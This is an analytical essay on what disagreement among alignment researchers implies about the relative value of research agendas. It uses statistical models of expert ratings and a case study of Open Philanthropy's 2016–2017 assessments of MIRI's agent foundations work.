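# What disagreement among alignment researchers shows about the relative value of their research programmes

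## The research programmes and the claim that some are vastly better

AI alignment research aims to make advanced AI systems do what people intend, and to let people notice when they don't and correct them. The field divides into many research programmes (often called "agendas"), each with its own account of how it would reduce the risk from AI. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* sorts roughly 800 links into about seventy programmes. Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry, so the descriptions are a guide to what researchers hope to achieve and don't establish whether they will succeed.

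Alignment researchers differ widely over which programmes deserve more people and money. Some say one programme is worth many times another. Other competent people in the field rate the same programmes quite differently, and it is not obvious how much this disagreement should reduce confidence in such claims.

### Four programmes

Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual work on what agents, goals and reasoning are. Its results are meant to hold for very capable systems however developers build them. Its researchers study decision theory, abstraction and what happens when an agent modifies itself. Researchers in one small branch, tiling agents, study how a system could rewrite itself and keep its goals. According to Arb Research, the plan is to develop a rigorous understanding of agents that would first yield impossibility results and conditions that any aligned system must meet,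 and eventually designs that stay safe while the system reflects on itself and changes. If this worked, developers would know what to build before they built something too capable to correct.

Interpretability explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal computations. The most ambitious version, reverse engineering, breaks a neural network into interacting parts, describes what each part computes, and then intervenes on the parts to check the description. Full success would let researchers predict how a model will act in untested situations, audit it for hidden goals and perhaps edit those goals. Other interpretability researchers have more modest aims, such as detecting when a model is lying.

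Scalable oversight covers methods that help people supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot easily judge unaided. In debate, AI systems argue opposing sides of a question before a judge, in the hope that true claims are easier to defend convincingly than false ones. In weak-to-strong generalisation, researchers use a weaker model to supervise a stronger one and record where the method fails. If these methods work, developers could keep training and checking systems whose work no human expert could grade directly.

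Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model can do things that would make it a threat, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out long, complex tasks on its own, or copying itself onto other computers. Good tests would show developers and regulators which of these capabilities a model has, and so which security measures it already needs. But testing doesn't change the model, so its value depends on someone acting on the results.

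### What the value of a programme means

Andrew Critch's *Some AI research areas* assesses areas by how much contributing to them or learning from them might help reduce existential risk from AI, and most people in these disputes have something similar in mind. The value of a programme is therefore the amount by which it lowers the probability of a catastrophe caused by advanced AI. If *p*(*n*) is that probability when *n* people work on the programme and everything else stays fixed, the whole programme is worth *p*(0) − *p*(*n*), and one more researcher is worth *p*(*n*) − *p*(*n* + 1).

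People easily confuse the average contribution of a researcher with the contribution of the next one to join. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* pointed out this mistake in a calculation that gave the alignment field a 10% chance of averting disaster and divided that by the number of people in the field. The result is the average contribution. The next person's contribution should be smaller, because 500 researchers would probably have much more than half the chance that 1,000 have. The commenter proposed assuming instead that each doubling of effort removes a certain share of the risk, at least over some range.

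That assumption matters a great deal when programmes differ in size. Arb Research estimated that 100 to 200 full-time equivalents work on reverse engineering and 1 to 10 on tiling agents. Suppose that headcount roughly measures effort and that doubling either programme would cut risk by the same amount. The value of one more person is then roughly proportional to 1/*n*, where *n* is the programme's current headcount, so a newcomer to tiling agents does between ten and two hundred times as much good as a newcomer to reverse engineering. A critic can reply that doubling tiling agents is worth far less, and the disputes are about questions like this. But crowding alone can produce a very large ratio of value per person between programmes that an observer would call equally promising. Here, "vastly better" means at least ten times as valuable per extra researcher or dollar. The claim is therefore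 about the next unit of effort and leaves open which programme has done more overall.

The other distinction is between a programme's expected value and its realised value. Expected value is the average of the programme's value across the ways things might go, weighted by how likely each looks on present evidence. Realised value is what the programme turns out to have contributed. 80,000 Hours' *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?*, a data review by a careers-advice organisation, illustrates the difference with a lottery in which a thousand people buy tickets and one wins. Every ticket was worth the same before the draw, but afterwards one was worth a great deal and the rest nothing. Smallpox eradication is a real example. The philosopher Toby Ord roughly estimates that it has saved lives at $25 each so far, but the campaign might have failed, so its expected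 value at the outset was lower than its realised value.

Most claims about alignment programmes concern expected value. One answer in the discussion *What are the best examples of progress in AI Safety research* gave interpretability a "modest chance" of detecting a serious problem in a trained model and causing people to change course. If that never happens, the work may contribute little, but it could still have been an excellent use of researchers' time. Realised value is also hard to observe. In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Braun set out to praise researchers whose ambitious safety projects had not succeeded. He planned a long list but abandoned it because he was uncomfortable including or excluding anyone's work without a more thorough analysis.

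The expected value of a research programme depends on the evidence used to estimate it. Two researchers with different evidence can therefore reach very different estimates for the same programme without either making a mistake in reasoning.

### The general claim and the specific claim

The general claim is that some programmes are vastly better than others, without specifying which. For example, someone might claim that a handful of the seventy or so programmes will do most of the good that alignment research ever does. The specific claim is that a particular programme is vastly better than another, for example that one more interpretability researcher is worth at least ten more in agent foundations.

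A person can accept that some programmes are vastly better than others without accepting that any particular programme is. Suppose there are ten programmes of equal size, one of which will turn out to be worth 100 units per researcher and the other nine 1 unit each. Someone with no idea which is the good one must value each at 10.9 units, so in expectation none beats any other. Now suppose this person comes to think that interpretability has a 50% chance of being the good one and divides the remaining probability equally among the rest. Interpretability's expected value rises to 50.5 units and each rival's falls to 6.5, a ratio of just under eight. If "vastly better" means at least ten times better in expectation, interpretability would need about a 57% chance of being the good one to qualify, even though one programme is certain to be worth a hundred times as much as each of the others.

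The specific claim therefore depends on both large differences in value between programmes and a fairly reliable way to tell in advance which are better. Disagreement among experts bears mostly on the second condition, because experts who favour different programmes may still agree that some are vastly better than others.

It is easier to conclude that one programme is vastly better than another when the other achieves almost nothing. As 80,000 Hours points out, the ratio between a good option and a bad one grows without limit as the bad one's effect approaches zero. A researcher who thinks that agent foundations will achieve practically nothing can therefore call interpretability vastly better without thinking highly of it. Some work may also do harm, in which case a ratio stops making sense. Kokotajlo (2020), a philosophical paper on how the effects of altruistic projects vary, adds a long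 tail of harmful outcomes to the familiar long tail of very good ones. Safety research that mainly helped companies build more capable systems sooner might be an example of harmful work.

### Why anyone expects large differences

The usual argument is that returns to this kind of work are heavy-tailed, meaning extreme outcomes are common enough that a few outliers dominate the average. Wealth is distributed this way, unlike human height. The best-known evidence comes from global health. In 2013 Ord reviewed cost-effectiveness estimates for about a hundred health interventions in poor countries and found that the best were around fifty times as cost-effective as the median. 80,000 Hours then gathered the comparable datasets it could find on health, social policy, education and climate. It found much the same pattern in the larger ones, where the top 2.5% of interventions were 8 to 20 times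 as cost-effective as the mean.

Those are backward-looking measurements, and part of the difference is luck and error. In Ord's data, insecticide-treated bed nets saved 90 years of healthy life per $1,000. Estimates from 2022 by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, imply about 6, a fifteenth of the original figure, though the nets remained among the best options known. Allowing for such shrinkage, 80,000 Hours guesses that the best measurable interventions in an area are 3 to 10 times as good as the mean, with the lower end more likely. It would widen that range by a further factor of 2 to 10 to include work whose effects nobody can measure beforehand, such as research, but it concedes that it bases this on impressions rather than data. None of the datasets covers AI safety. They are suggestive support for the general claim, but the differences they imply are uncomfortably close to the tenfold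 line.

Another argument for large differences between programmes is that when success requires several steps to all work, their chances multiply, so modest differences at each step become large ones overall. A programme with five steps that each have an 80% chance succeeds about 33% of the time. At 50% a step, it succeeds about 3% of the time, less than a tenth as often. Similarly, two researchers who differ only moderately on the chance of each step in the plan for agent foundations can differ by a factor of ten on the chance that the whole plan succeeds.

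Multiplying factors does not guarantee a heavy tail, however. In the comments on *How much does performance differ between people*, one reader simulated lognormal distributions, which are bell curves on a logarithmic scale and tend to arise when many independent factors multiply. With a variance of 1 on the log scale, the top 1% of cases held 9.5% of the total value. With a variance of 0.1, they held only 2.2%. About one in ten random pairs differs by a factor of ten or more in the wider distribution, and practically none does in the narrower one. If alignment programmes resembled either, most claims that one specific programme is vastly better than another would be false, even though a few were true. For four in ten pairs to differ by a factor of ten or more, the log variance would have to be about 4.

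Ben Pace argued that impact in AI safety is heavy-tailed in a public exchange with Richard Ngo about whether people should go into AI policy. According to Ngo's summary, *Some cruxes on impactful alternatives to AI policy work*, Pace holds that the impact small groups can have has become much more heavy-tailed since the industrial revolution, so people who want to reduce existential risk should put real effort into high-variance strategies. Ngo agreed that success has become more unequal but denied that impact has. Calculus, for example, would have been invented without Newton, because Leibniz invented it independently. On this view, a research programme that reaches an important result a year before someone else would have deserves credit for that year. Ngo did concede that a small group seemed to be having a large influence on existential risk, and said he was not sure how to reconcile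 this with the rest of his view. Their argument was about strategies in general, so it doesn't show that any technical programme is more valuable than another.

### Two readings of the disagreement

Experts might differ by a factor of ten in how they rate the same programme. If they are similarly competent and have seen much the same evidence, their ratings probably contain a lot of noise or personal taste, and none of them has good reason to be very confident that a particular programme is best. Alternatively, some experts may know relevant things that others do not, perhaps because they have done the work or seen unpublished results. In that case, a confident claim may be well founded, and the ratings differ mainly because the others lack that information.

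If unequal information explains the disagreement, the disagreement should shrink when people share what they know, gain experience or see new results. Disagreement that survives all three must have another cause. The test is imperfect, since people also converge out of deference or fashion, and some disagreements about programmes are really disagreements about the world. Ngo thought that a technical solution to AI safety would probably be found but might well be badly overseen, while Pace thought a solution unlikely but expected it to be used well if it came. Information about a particular research programme would not have settled that disagreement.

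The evidence includes public arguments among researchers over agent foundations from 2016 to 2024 and over interpretability from 2023 to 2026. Between 2020 and 2022, a few people compared the programmes using explicit numbers. Two open surveys collected the views of the wider alignment community, and a 2025 survey covered experts' views on 105 research areas. Alignment has few settled outcomes, so this evidence is compared with the record of expert prediction in other fields, where people can check ratings of research against results. Philosophers have also long argued over whether someone may keep a confident view that equally competent people reject.

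## What a spread of ratings can show about differences in value

Suppose several experts each rate the value of several research programmes numerically. One programme may get a higher rating than another because it is more valuable, because a more generous person rated it, or because someone made a mistake. Nobody can observe these causes separately, but statisticians have a standard way to estimate how much each contributes. These estimates give a rough idea of how large a difference in value the ratings support.

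### A model of the ratings

Claims that one programme is vastly better than another are claims about ratios. It therefore helps to put the ratings on a logarithmic scale to base 10, where one unit is a factor of ten and two units are a factor of 100. Each rating is then a sum:

*x* = *μ* + *r* + *c* + *v*

Here *μ* is the average true value of all the programmes, and *r* is how far this programme's true value lies above or below that average. "True value" means the expected value that someone would assign if they had all the evidence now available to anyone in the field. The rater's severity, *c*, shifts all of that person's ratings by the same amount, and *v* is the remaining error. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) uses this equation for repeated clinical measurements, but it isn't specific to medicine.

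A pessimist may rate every programme a hundred times lower than an optimist does and still agree with the optimist about the ratio between any two. When one person rates two programmes, their severity scales both ratings by the same factor, so it does not affect the ratio.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in ratings, after removing severity, that comes from true differences between programmes:

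ICC = variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

This is the "consistency" version of the ICC. The "absolute agreement" version also counts severity as unwanted variation, so it is lower whenever some raters are harsher than others. If true values, severity and errors each have a standard deviation of 1, the consistency ICC is 0.5 and the absolute agreement ICC is 0.33. Liljequist and colleagues call reliability evidently poor when the ICC is 0.5 or lower, which means the unwanted variation is at least as large as the variation of interest. Researchers often regard values above 0.8 or 0.9 as good or excellent.

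Because the ICC is a ratio, it doesn't show how large the true differences are. It is 0.5 whether true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1 or both have a standard deviation of 0.1, although in the second case practically no two programmes differ tenfold. The ICC also depends on which programmes the survey includes. Adding some hopeless programmes to a list of ones that everyone takes seriously will raise it, even though the raters are no more careful.

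### How much of a hundredfold gap is real

If the true values and the errors both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, about half of all pairs of programmes truly differ in value by a factor of ten or more. This assumption therefore favours the general claim.

One expert rates programme A 100 times as high as programme B, a gap of 2 units. This gap is the sum of the difference between the two true values, which has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, and the difference between the two errors, which also has a variance of 2. True differences therefore account for half the variance of such gaps, so the best estimate of the true gap is half the observed one, or 1 unit, which is a factor of ten. The remaining uncertainty has a variance of 2 × 2 / (2 + 2) = 1. Since the best estimate is exactly tenfold, there is a 50% chance that A is at least ten times as valuable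 as B.

If nine experts rate both programmes, again with an average gap of 2 units, and their errors are independent, averaging divides the error variance by nine. We then keep 1 / (1 + 1/9) = 0.9 of the gap, which is 1.8 units, or a factor of about 63. The remaining standard deviation is 0.45 units. A tenfold gap, or 1 unit, is 1.8 standard deviations below the estimate, so the chance that the true gap is at least tenfold is 96%.

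Alignment researchers' errors are unlikely to be independent, because they read much the same material and talk to each other. Suppose that their errors about a given programme correlate at 0.5, because half the variance of each person's error comes from a mistake that all nine share. Averaging reduces only the individual half, so the error variance of the average is 0.5 + 0.5/9 = 0.56. The share to keep falls to 1 / 1.56 = 0.64, which leaves 1.29 units, or a factor of about 19.

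| Raters behind an observed gap of 100 times | Share of the gap to keep | Expected gap | Chance that A is at least ten times as valuable | Chance that B is really better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 50% | 10 times | 50% | 16% |
| Nine, independent errors | 90% | 63 times | 96% | under 0.1% |
| Nine, errors correlated at 0.5 | 64% | 19 times | 63% | 6% |
| Any very large number, errors correlated at 0.5 | 67% | 22 times | 66% | 5% |

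If the two programmes are equally uncertain in value, the expected gap also equals the ratio of their expected values. The tenfold threshold refers to this ratio.

If raters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, nine raters provide only as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them can provide more than two independent raters would. Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived limits of this kind in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and called the upper bounds "remarkably low". A commenter on *How much do you believe your results* described a similar model for trials of social interventions, in which each estimate is a true effect plus noise, and the noise shrinks as the trial recruits more people. A panel of experts gains much less from adding members who share the existing members' mistakes.

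Shared error also makes the visible spread smaller. With independent errors, ratings of the same programme have a standard deviation of 1 unit after removing severity. With a correlation of 0.5 between raters' errors, the standard deviation is only 0.71, because the error they share doesn't make their ratings differ. An outsider who assumed that the visible spread reflected all the error would put the ICC at 0.75 instead of 0.5. They would conclude that A is about 85 times as valuable as B and that the chance of the true gap being at least tenfold is above 99%. The correct figures are 19 times and 63%. So a pooled rating may be less reliable even when the experts agree more closely.

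These results also depend on how much the programmes differ in true value, and nobody knows the right standard deviation for alignment research. If it is 0.5 instead of 1, only about 16% of pairs differ tenfold. When a single expert reports a hundredfold gap, the expected gap is then about 2.5 times, and the chance of a tenfold gap is 17%. With nine independent experts, these figures rise to 24 times and 84%. Someone who doubts that programmes differ greatly in value should therefore also be more sceptical of any claim that one programme is far more valuable than another.

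### One person's claim and a pooled claim

A wide spread of ratings weakens a specific claim that rests on one person's judgement, because it shows how large a typical rater's errors are. That person can reply that their own errors are smaller, which is plausible if they have information that other raters lack.

A claim about the average rating can still hold despite the same spread, because people who disagree a good deal individually can produce a very stable average. In *Measuring how motivation affects information quality assessment*, players of a game rated six items for qualities such as completeness and accuracy. The intraclass correlations (ICCs) were between 0.31 and 0.77 for a single player's ratings, but 0.99 or higher for the average of roughly 265 players.

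A stable average need not be accurate. An ICC near 1 means another panel of the same kind would produce nearly the same average, including any shared mistakes. *Collected Notes on Aldrich-Mckelevey Scaling* (2023) makes a related point using a model that divides forecasts into bias, information and noise. Averaging reduces noise but does not necessarily reduce bias or add information.

A wide spread of ratings also doesn't show that programmes are equal in value. Suppose nine raters make independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. If the programmes were equally valuable, their average ratings would still differ by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.33. If the true values also had a standard deviation of 1, that figure would rise to 1.05, but the raters would disagree about any given programme just as much. Evidence on equality therefore comes from how far apart the averages are.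 Even this evidence is ambiguous, because if the raters' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the averages of equally valuable programmes would have a standard deviation of 0.75.

*The Curious Anomaly of Skewed Judgment Distributions and Systematic Error* discusses the diversity prediction theorem, under which the squared error of the average estimate equals the average squared error of the individuals minus the variance of their estimates. The spread of a panel's estimates therefore can't show by itself how accurate their average is. For example, two panels' estimates could both have a variance of 1 on a base-10 log scale. If the individuals' average squared error is 1 in the first panel, that panel's average is exactly right. If it is 5 in the second, that panel's average is off by 2 units, a factor of 100.

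In some fields, people can measure both the dispersion of experts' judgements and their error. *Experts' earning forecasts*, a study of financial analysts, defines the dispersion of analysts' forecasts of a company's earnings separately from the error, the gap between forecast and actual earnings. Surveys of alignment researchers provide only the dispersion.

### Weighting raters by precision

So far every rater has counted equally, but if some know much more than others, their ratings should count for more. The economists Bates and Granger gave the classic rule for this in a 1969 paper on combining forecasts. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) gives its general form, in which the weights depend on the variances of the forecasters' errors and on how those errors correlate. When errors are independent, each person's weight is proportional to their precision, which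 is one divided by their error variance.

Suppose that nine raters, each with an error standard deviation of 1, see no difference between A and B on average. A tenth rater, with an error standard deviation of a third, rates A 100 times as high as B. Weighting everyone equally gives a gap of 0.2 units, or about 1.6 times. But the tenth rater's precision is 9, equal to that of the other nine combined, so weighting by precision gives a gap of 1 unit, or ten times. The discount for remaining error reduces this to about nine times, so the specific claim very nearly holds even though nine of the ten raters reject it.

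That conclusion depends entirely on the tenth rater being so much better informed, and a rater's precision is hard to estimate. Wang and colleagues describe a "forecast combination puzzle", in which simple averages often beat elaborate weighting schemes that should in theory do better. In one comparison of forecasts of economic growth and unemployment, few schemes outperformed the simple average. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) also reports that the Bates and Granger weights perform poorly in practice. This is partly because the weights are estimates and add their own error.

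Weights for economic forecasters can at least be estimated from their past errors. Alignment researchers have hardly any settled outcomes to be judged against, so giving one researcher nine times the weight of another needs a different justification, such as their experience or the evidence they have seen. An equal-weight average is a sensible default, though it will understate the support for a specific claim if only a few researchers have the relevant information.

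### Why ratios need a common unit

Ratings are often ratios, and averaging ratios can give contradictory results. Suppose half the experts say programme A is 100 times as valuable as programme B, and half say B is 100 times as valuable as A. The average ratio of A to B is (100 + 0.01) / 2, or about 50, and so is the average ratio of B to A. Each programme appears to be about 50 times as valuable as the other, because a ratio of 100 raises the average far more than a ratio of 0.01 lowers it.

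This is a form of the two envelopes problem, in which each of two envelopes seems to be worth more than the other. *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, which concerns comparisons between human and animal welfare, gives a milder version. If one kind of experience is equally likely to matter twice as much as another or half as much, each has an expected value of 1.25 when the other is the unit of measurement. The essay also quotes Holden Karnofsky, who in 2018 was weighing grants for people against grants for animals. Measuring everything in improved human lives implied giving a great deal to chickens. When he used improved chicken lives as the unit, even a 10% chance that humans matter astronomically more was enough to favour grants for people.

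The trap also appears in the example with a single rater. The best estimate there was that A is ten times as valuable as B, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. Averaging the possible ratios of A to B gives about 142, because a few enormous ratios dominate. Averaging the ratios of B to A gives about 1.4, which makes B look slightly better even though A's expected value is ten times as high.

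The remedy is to express both values in one unit, average each separately, and take the ratio last. For alignment programmes, that unit is the reduction in risk from a fixed amount of extra effort. Suppose one camp thinks A would remove 1 percentage point of risk and B 0.01, while an equally large camp thinks A would remove 0.001 and B 0.1. The average is about 0.5 for A and 0.055 for B, so A is about nine times as valuable. If the second camp instead thinks A would remove 0.1 points and B 10, then B is about nine times as valuable. In both cases the camps' ratios are 100 to 1 in opposite directions, but the camp that expects more from its preferred programme has more influence on the result.

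A survey that collects only ratios therefore omits how much respondents think research can achieve in total, which its readers need to know. This matters most when a programme's value depends on how hard alignment is, because people then disagree about that total as well as about each programme's share of it.

Averaging logarithms avoids the contradiction, since the two camps' gaps of +2 and −2 average to zero in either direction. This method makes sense if both camps are making noisy estimates of the same quantity. If the camps describe two ways the world might be, one should average the amounts themselves, because an option that does a lot of good in one is valuable even if it does nothing in the other.

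Ratings do not always share a common unit. According to *The moral two envelopes problem and the moral weights*, Brian Tomasik holds that the problem has no solution when people compare values across moral theories, because each theory's numbers make sense only within that theory. Most alignment researchers can at least agree to use reductions in the risk of catastrophe as a unit. But Tomasik's objection may still apply where they disagree about which outcomes are catastrophic, or how much worse one is than another.

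### Where the spread comes from

The model combines everything except true value and severity into a single error term. That is enough to calculate how much to discount a gap, but the error term can contain several different things.

Some experts may have information that others lack. *Partial Information Framework* (Satopää, Jensen and colleagues, 2015) contrasts this with the usual assumption that forecasters all see the same truth through random noise. In its model, each forecaster reports the expected value given the information they use. A person with no special information would rate every programme near the average, while a well-informed person's ratings would vary more between programmes. Extreme ratings can therefore be a sign of knowledge, but equally of overconfidence.

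If an expert who reports a hundredfold gap has already allowed for everything he or she doesn't know, the gap is a best estimate and nobody should halve it. The discount is for raters who report an impression without making that allowance. Averaging ratings can also understate the gap when experts know different things. Suppose one expert knows a fact that makes A ten times as valuable relative to B, and a second knows a separate fact with the same effect. Each rates A ten times as high as B, so their average is also ten, but someone who knew both facts would rate A 100 times as high.

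Satopää and colleagues tested their model on probability forecasts of political events and on 416 students' guesses of the weights of 20 people in photographs. It predicted the outcomes better than standard methods that treat differences between people's estimates as noise. The students had all seen the same photographs, so their "information" differed in which parts of each photograph they used. The model also assumes that everyone would interpret the same information in the same way, which they acknowledge may be false. Two people who visit a company may forecast different revenues because one studies its technology and the other listens to its managers. Alignment researchers who read the same paper can differ in a similar way.

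Ratings also differ because raters make different assumptions about the world, as Ngo and Pace did. These assumptions may rest on evidence, but they are often broad judgements that no particular piece of evidence would change.

Raters' own inconsistency also adds to the spread. Someone who rates twenty programmes might rate them differently a month later without having learned anything in between. A survey can measure this by asking the same people twice. Otherwise, readers can't separate inconsistency from real differences of opinion.

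Some raters also give almost everything a 6 or a 7 out of 10, while others use the whole scale. Adjusting for each rater's severity corrects for differences in their averages but not in the range of scores they use. If the scale has no stated unit, nobody knows whether a programme rated 8 is supposed to be twice as valuable as one rated 6 or a hundred times as valuable.

Finally, researchers choose programmes they believe in, which makes their enthusiasm weaker evidence than it looks. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) explains why this happens for decisions in general. Whoever picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than the estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased, because the highest one probably contains an upward error. Under the assumptions of the worked example, someone who rates seventy programmes will on average rate the top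 one at more than 2,000 times the value of a typical programme, while its true value will on average be only about 50 times that of a typical one. If this person then joins the top programme and answers a survey as one of its specialists, the survey records the inflated rating as expert opinion.

### Tests for unequal information

Only the first of these sources gives outsiders a reason to side with a particular group of experts. The sources should respond differently to discussion, experience, specialisation and new results, so surveys and public debates can help tell them apart.

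| Source of the spread | Discussion | Experience and specialisation | New results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal information | Shrinks, if people can put what they know into words | Shrinks | Shrinks |
| Different assumptions about the world | Mostly remains | Mostly remains | Shrinks if the results bear on the assumptions |
| A rater's inconsistency | May shrink a little | May shrink | Mostly remains |
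| Different use of the scale | Shrinks if raters agree on a unit | Mostly remains | Mostly remains |
| Self-selection | Mostly remains | Shrinks within a programme and may grow between programmes | Shrinks if both sides accept the results |

Discussion is the easiest change to arrange, but its effects are the hardest to interpret because people also move towards each other for social reasons. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, found that when people learned of others' estimates, their own became less diverse and they grew more confident, but the group became no more accurate. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes how this can happen in a group that is already biased. People move towards the more common answers, so the estimates cluster around the wrong value and the group appears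 to agree.

Other experiments were more favourable to discussion. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) cites earlier work in which people made more accurate estimates when they received feedback, as either statistics or arguments, than when they received none. It also describes the Delphi method, in which people answer private questionnaires over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* calls the findings in this area conflicting and attributes part of the conflict to how the first estimates are distributed.

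Estimates can also converge while some become more accurate and others less. *Adolescents show collective intelligence which can be driven by a geometric mean* reports an experiment in which teenagers made private estimates, discussed them, agreed on a group answer, and then estimated privately again. The estimates within each group became strongly correlated. The group's answer was closer to the truth than the initial private estimate for 96 participants and no closer for 51. The final private estimate was closer than the initial one for only 76 participants and no closer for 71. Someone who saw only the convergence would have overestimated how much individuals had learned.

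It therefore helps to look at the direction in which people revise their ratings, as well as at the spread. If one side has information that the other lacks, the less informed side should change its ratings more and be able to name the fact or argument that changed its mind. If each side knows something different, both may end up outside the range of their original ratings, like the two experts who together knew enough to rate A at 100 times B. Social pressure tends to pull everyone towards the most common view without giving them new reasons.

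Discussion can also fail to reveal unequal information. An experienced researcher may have a good sense of which projects tend to fail without being able to explain it, so an hour's argument would not narrow the spread. Comparing veterans with newcomers can detect such knowledge. If experience informs people, veterans' ratings should be closer together than newcomers' ratings. But veterans may also agree because they trained in the same places, or because people with other views left the field.

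Comparisons of specialists' ratings have to allow for self-selection. If interpretability researchers agree that interpretability is valuable, that is weak evidence of its value, because most people who thought otherwise would have chosen different work. Agreement between researchers in different programmes is stronger evidence, especially when specialists rate a rival programme above their own or outsiders raise their ratings after examining the work closely.

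New results are the best test where they exist, because they come from outside the group and people can often say beforehand what would count as success. They are most informative when supporters and critics predicted different results and the side that was wrong then changed its ratings. If both sides expected the result, their ratings should hardly change, and the remaining spread is little evidence of who is better informed.

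## The dispute over agent foundations, 2016 to 2024

The dispute is a good case for these tests because people who knew each other's work well argued about agent foundations for years. Much of the research came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit founded in 2000 that turned to technical research full time in 2013. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy was both a major funder of MIRI and one of its most thorough critics.

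### Open Philanthropy's review in 2016

In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more full-time researchers. Open Philanthropy wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute, so it asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff when choosing results to submit. MIRI submitted five results from the previous eighteen months that it thought noteworthy. Four concerned logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to check. The fifth concerned how a computer system can reason reliably about systems like itself.

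Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers reviewed each of the four papers. The advisers were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, all of whom worked on machine learning or AI safety. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student wrote outside reviews. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth result, a method called logical induction for assigning such probabilities and improving them over time, and presented it in person to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy programme officer. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the programme would make advanced AI safer. Staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

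Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress, and that agent foundations had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it might fund. Most reviewers thought the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The main exception was the paper on self-reference, which one reviewer believed relatively few computer scientists could have written. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the programme was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

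Open Philanthropy was less sure about the programme's relevance than about its pace, and called its conclusion on relevance particularly tentative. Some advisers thought versions of the programme could be very valuable if researchers pursued them well.

Before the reviews, MIRI predicted that reviewers would probably not be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not its progress was substantial. If MIRI was right, the reviews are weak evidence about its progress. Suppose the chance of unimpressed reviews was 80% if progress was good and 95% if it was poor. Someone who initially thought good and poor progress equally likely should then lower the chance of good progress only from 50% to 46%. But an organisation whose work was weak would also benefit from making such a prediction. Dewey later gave a reason to take the reviews more seriously. The reviewers had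 generally described the papers' questions and conclusions accurately, and some had praised individual papers. He would have expected cruder and more dismissive reviews if the problem had been poor communication or MIRI's distance from academia.

In the end Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 for one year, which MIRI (2016) announced as its largest grant to date. Open Philanthropy made the grant because it thought the field benefited from people who studied how standard approaches could go wrong, wanted to recognise MIRI's early work in explaining the alignment problem, and doubted its own assessment. Christiano had thought about the relevant questions for longer than the other advisers and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI, which Open Philanthropy suggested might reflect a deeper understanding. We would expect this pattern if the better-informed people were right about agent foundations,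 but the evidence is one person's view, and he had worked with MIRI before.

### Dewey's estimates and the 2017 grant

In July 2017 Dewey published his own assessment of what MIRI called "highly reliable agent design", the core of agent foundations. He described the research's aim as a complete and principled account of how an AI system should reason and make decisions. As he understood it, MIRI argued that people will be unable to correct sufficiently capable AI systems, that even minor design mistakes could make such systems catastrophically misaligned, and that designers without a satisfying theory of reasoning will probably make many such mistakes. Dewey agreed that some mistakes would be catastrophic and that existing theories were unsatisfying, but he doubted that the kind of theory MIRI wanted would help much.

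He gave the theory about a 25% chance of applying to early advanced AI. He knew of no case in which researchers had used a complete set of axioms to prevent or fix a problem in a real AI system, and researchers had told him that relating modern systems to such axioms would be extremely difficult. The programme also had few strong supporters among AI researchers. Given both points, he gave the programme about a 20% chance of helping significantly if it matured while little other alignment research took place.

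Dewey also thought researchers could probably train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. If that worked, agent foundations would have little left to contribute. He put the chance that other research, especially this kind, was more promising at roughly 75%, and lowered his estimate for agent foundations to around 10%.

The drop from 20% to 10% comes entirely from Dewey's opinion of rival programmes. Two people could agree about everything in agent foundations and still value it differently if only one of them expects the alternatives to work. Dewey suspected that this explained much of his disagreement with MIRI. He was unsure how much they disagreed about whether the theory would apply, but MIRI thought it very unlikely that other research could make up for a lack of progress in its own.

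None of these figures implies that a rival programme is ten times as valuable per extra researcher. Dewey thought it would be a mistake to give MIRI's views only a 1% chance of being closer to the truth than his. A 10% chance was enough to make him keen to support some work on agent foundations, because few other funders or AI researchers were likely to take it up. He thought MIRI was about the right size to find out whether the programme was more important than it looked.

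Dewey's assessment was also not independent of the 2016 review. His view that the programme lacked support among AI researchers probably rested mainly on the technical advisers' opinion, and his optimism about learning from people drew heavily on Christiano's writing. Counting Dewey, the advisers and Open Philanthropy as three independent judgements would therefore overstate the evidence against agent foundations.

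Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, replied that Dewey was looking for the wrong kind of precedent. One of Dewey's examples was AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that has had little influence on real systems. Soares thought this was partly because AIXI combined ideas that the field already used. He considered the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes a better comparison, because such basic theory helps people choose the right tools for a problem and recognise progress. Both men knew this history and disagreed about which part of it agent foundations resembled, so more facts about AIXI would not have settled the dispute.

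That October, Open Philanthropy (2017) gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, which was not far below the annual amount it had decided against in 2016. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher. The reviewer was interested in AI safety, and the wider field regarded their work as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with comparable credentials who was as enthusiastic. By then it had also made several other grants in the area, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement of MIRI.

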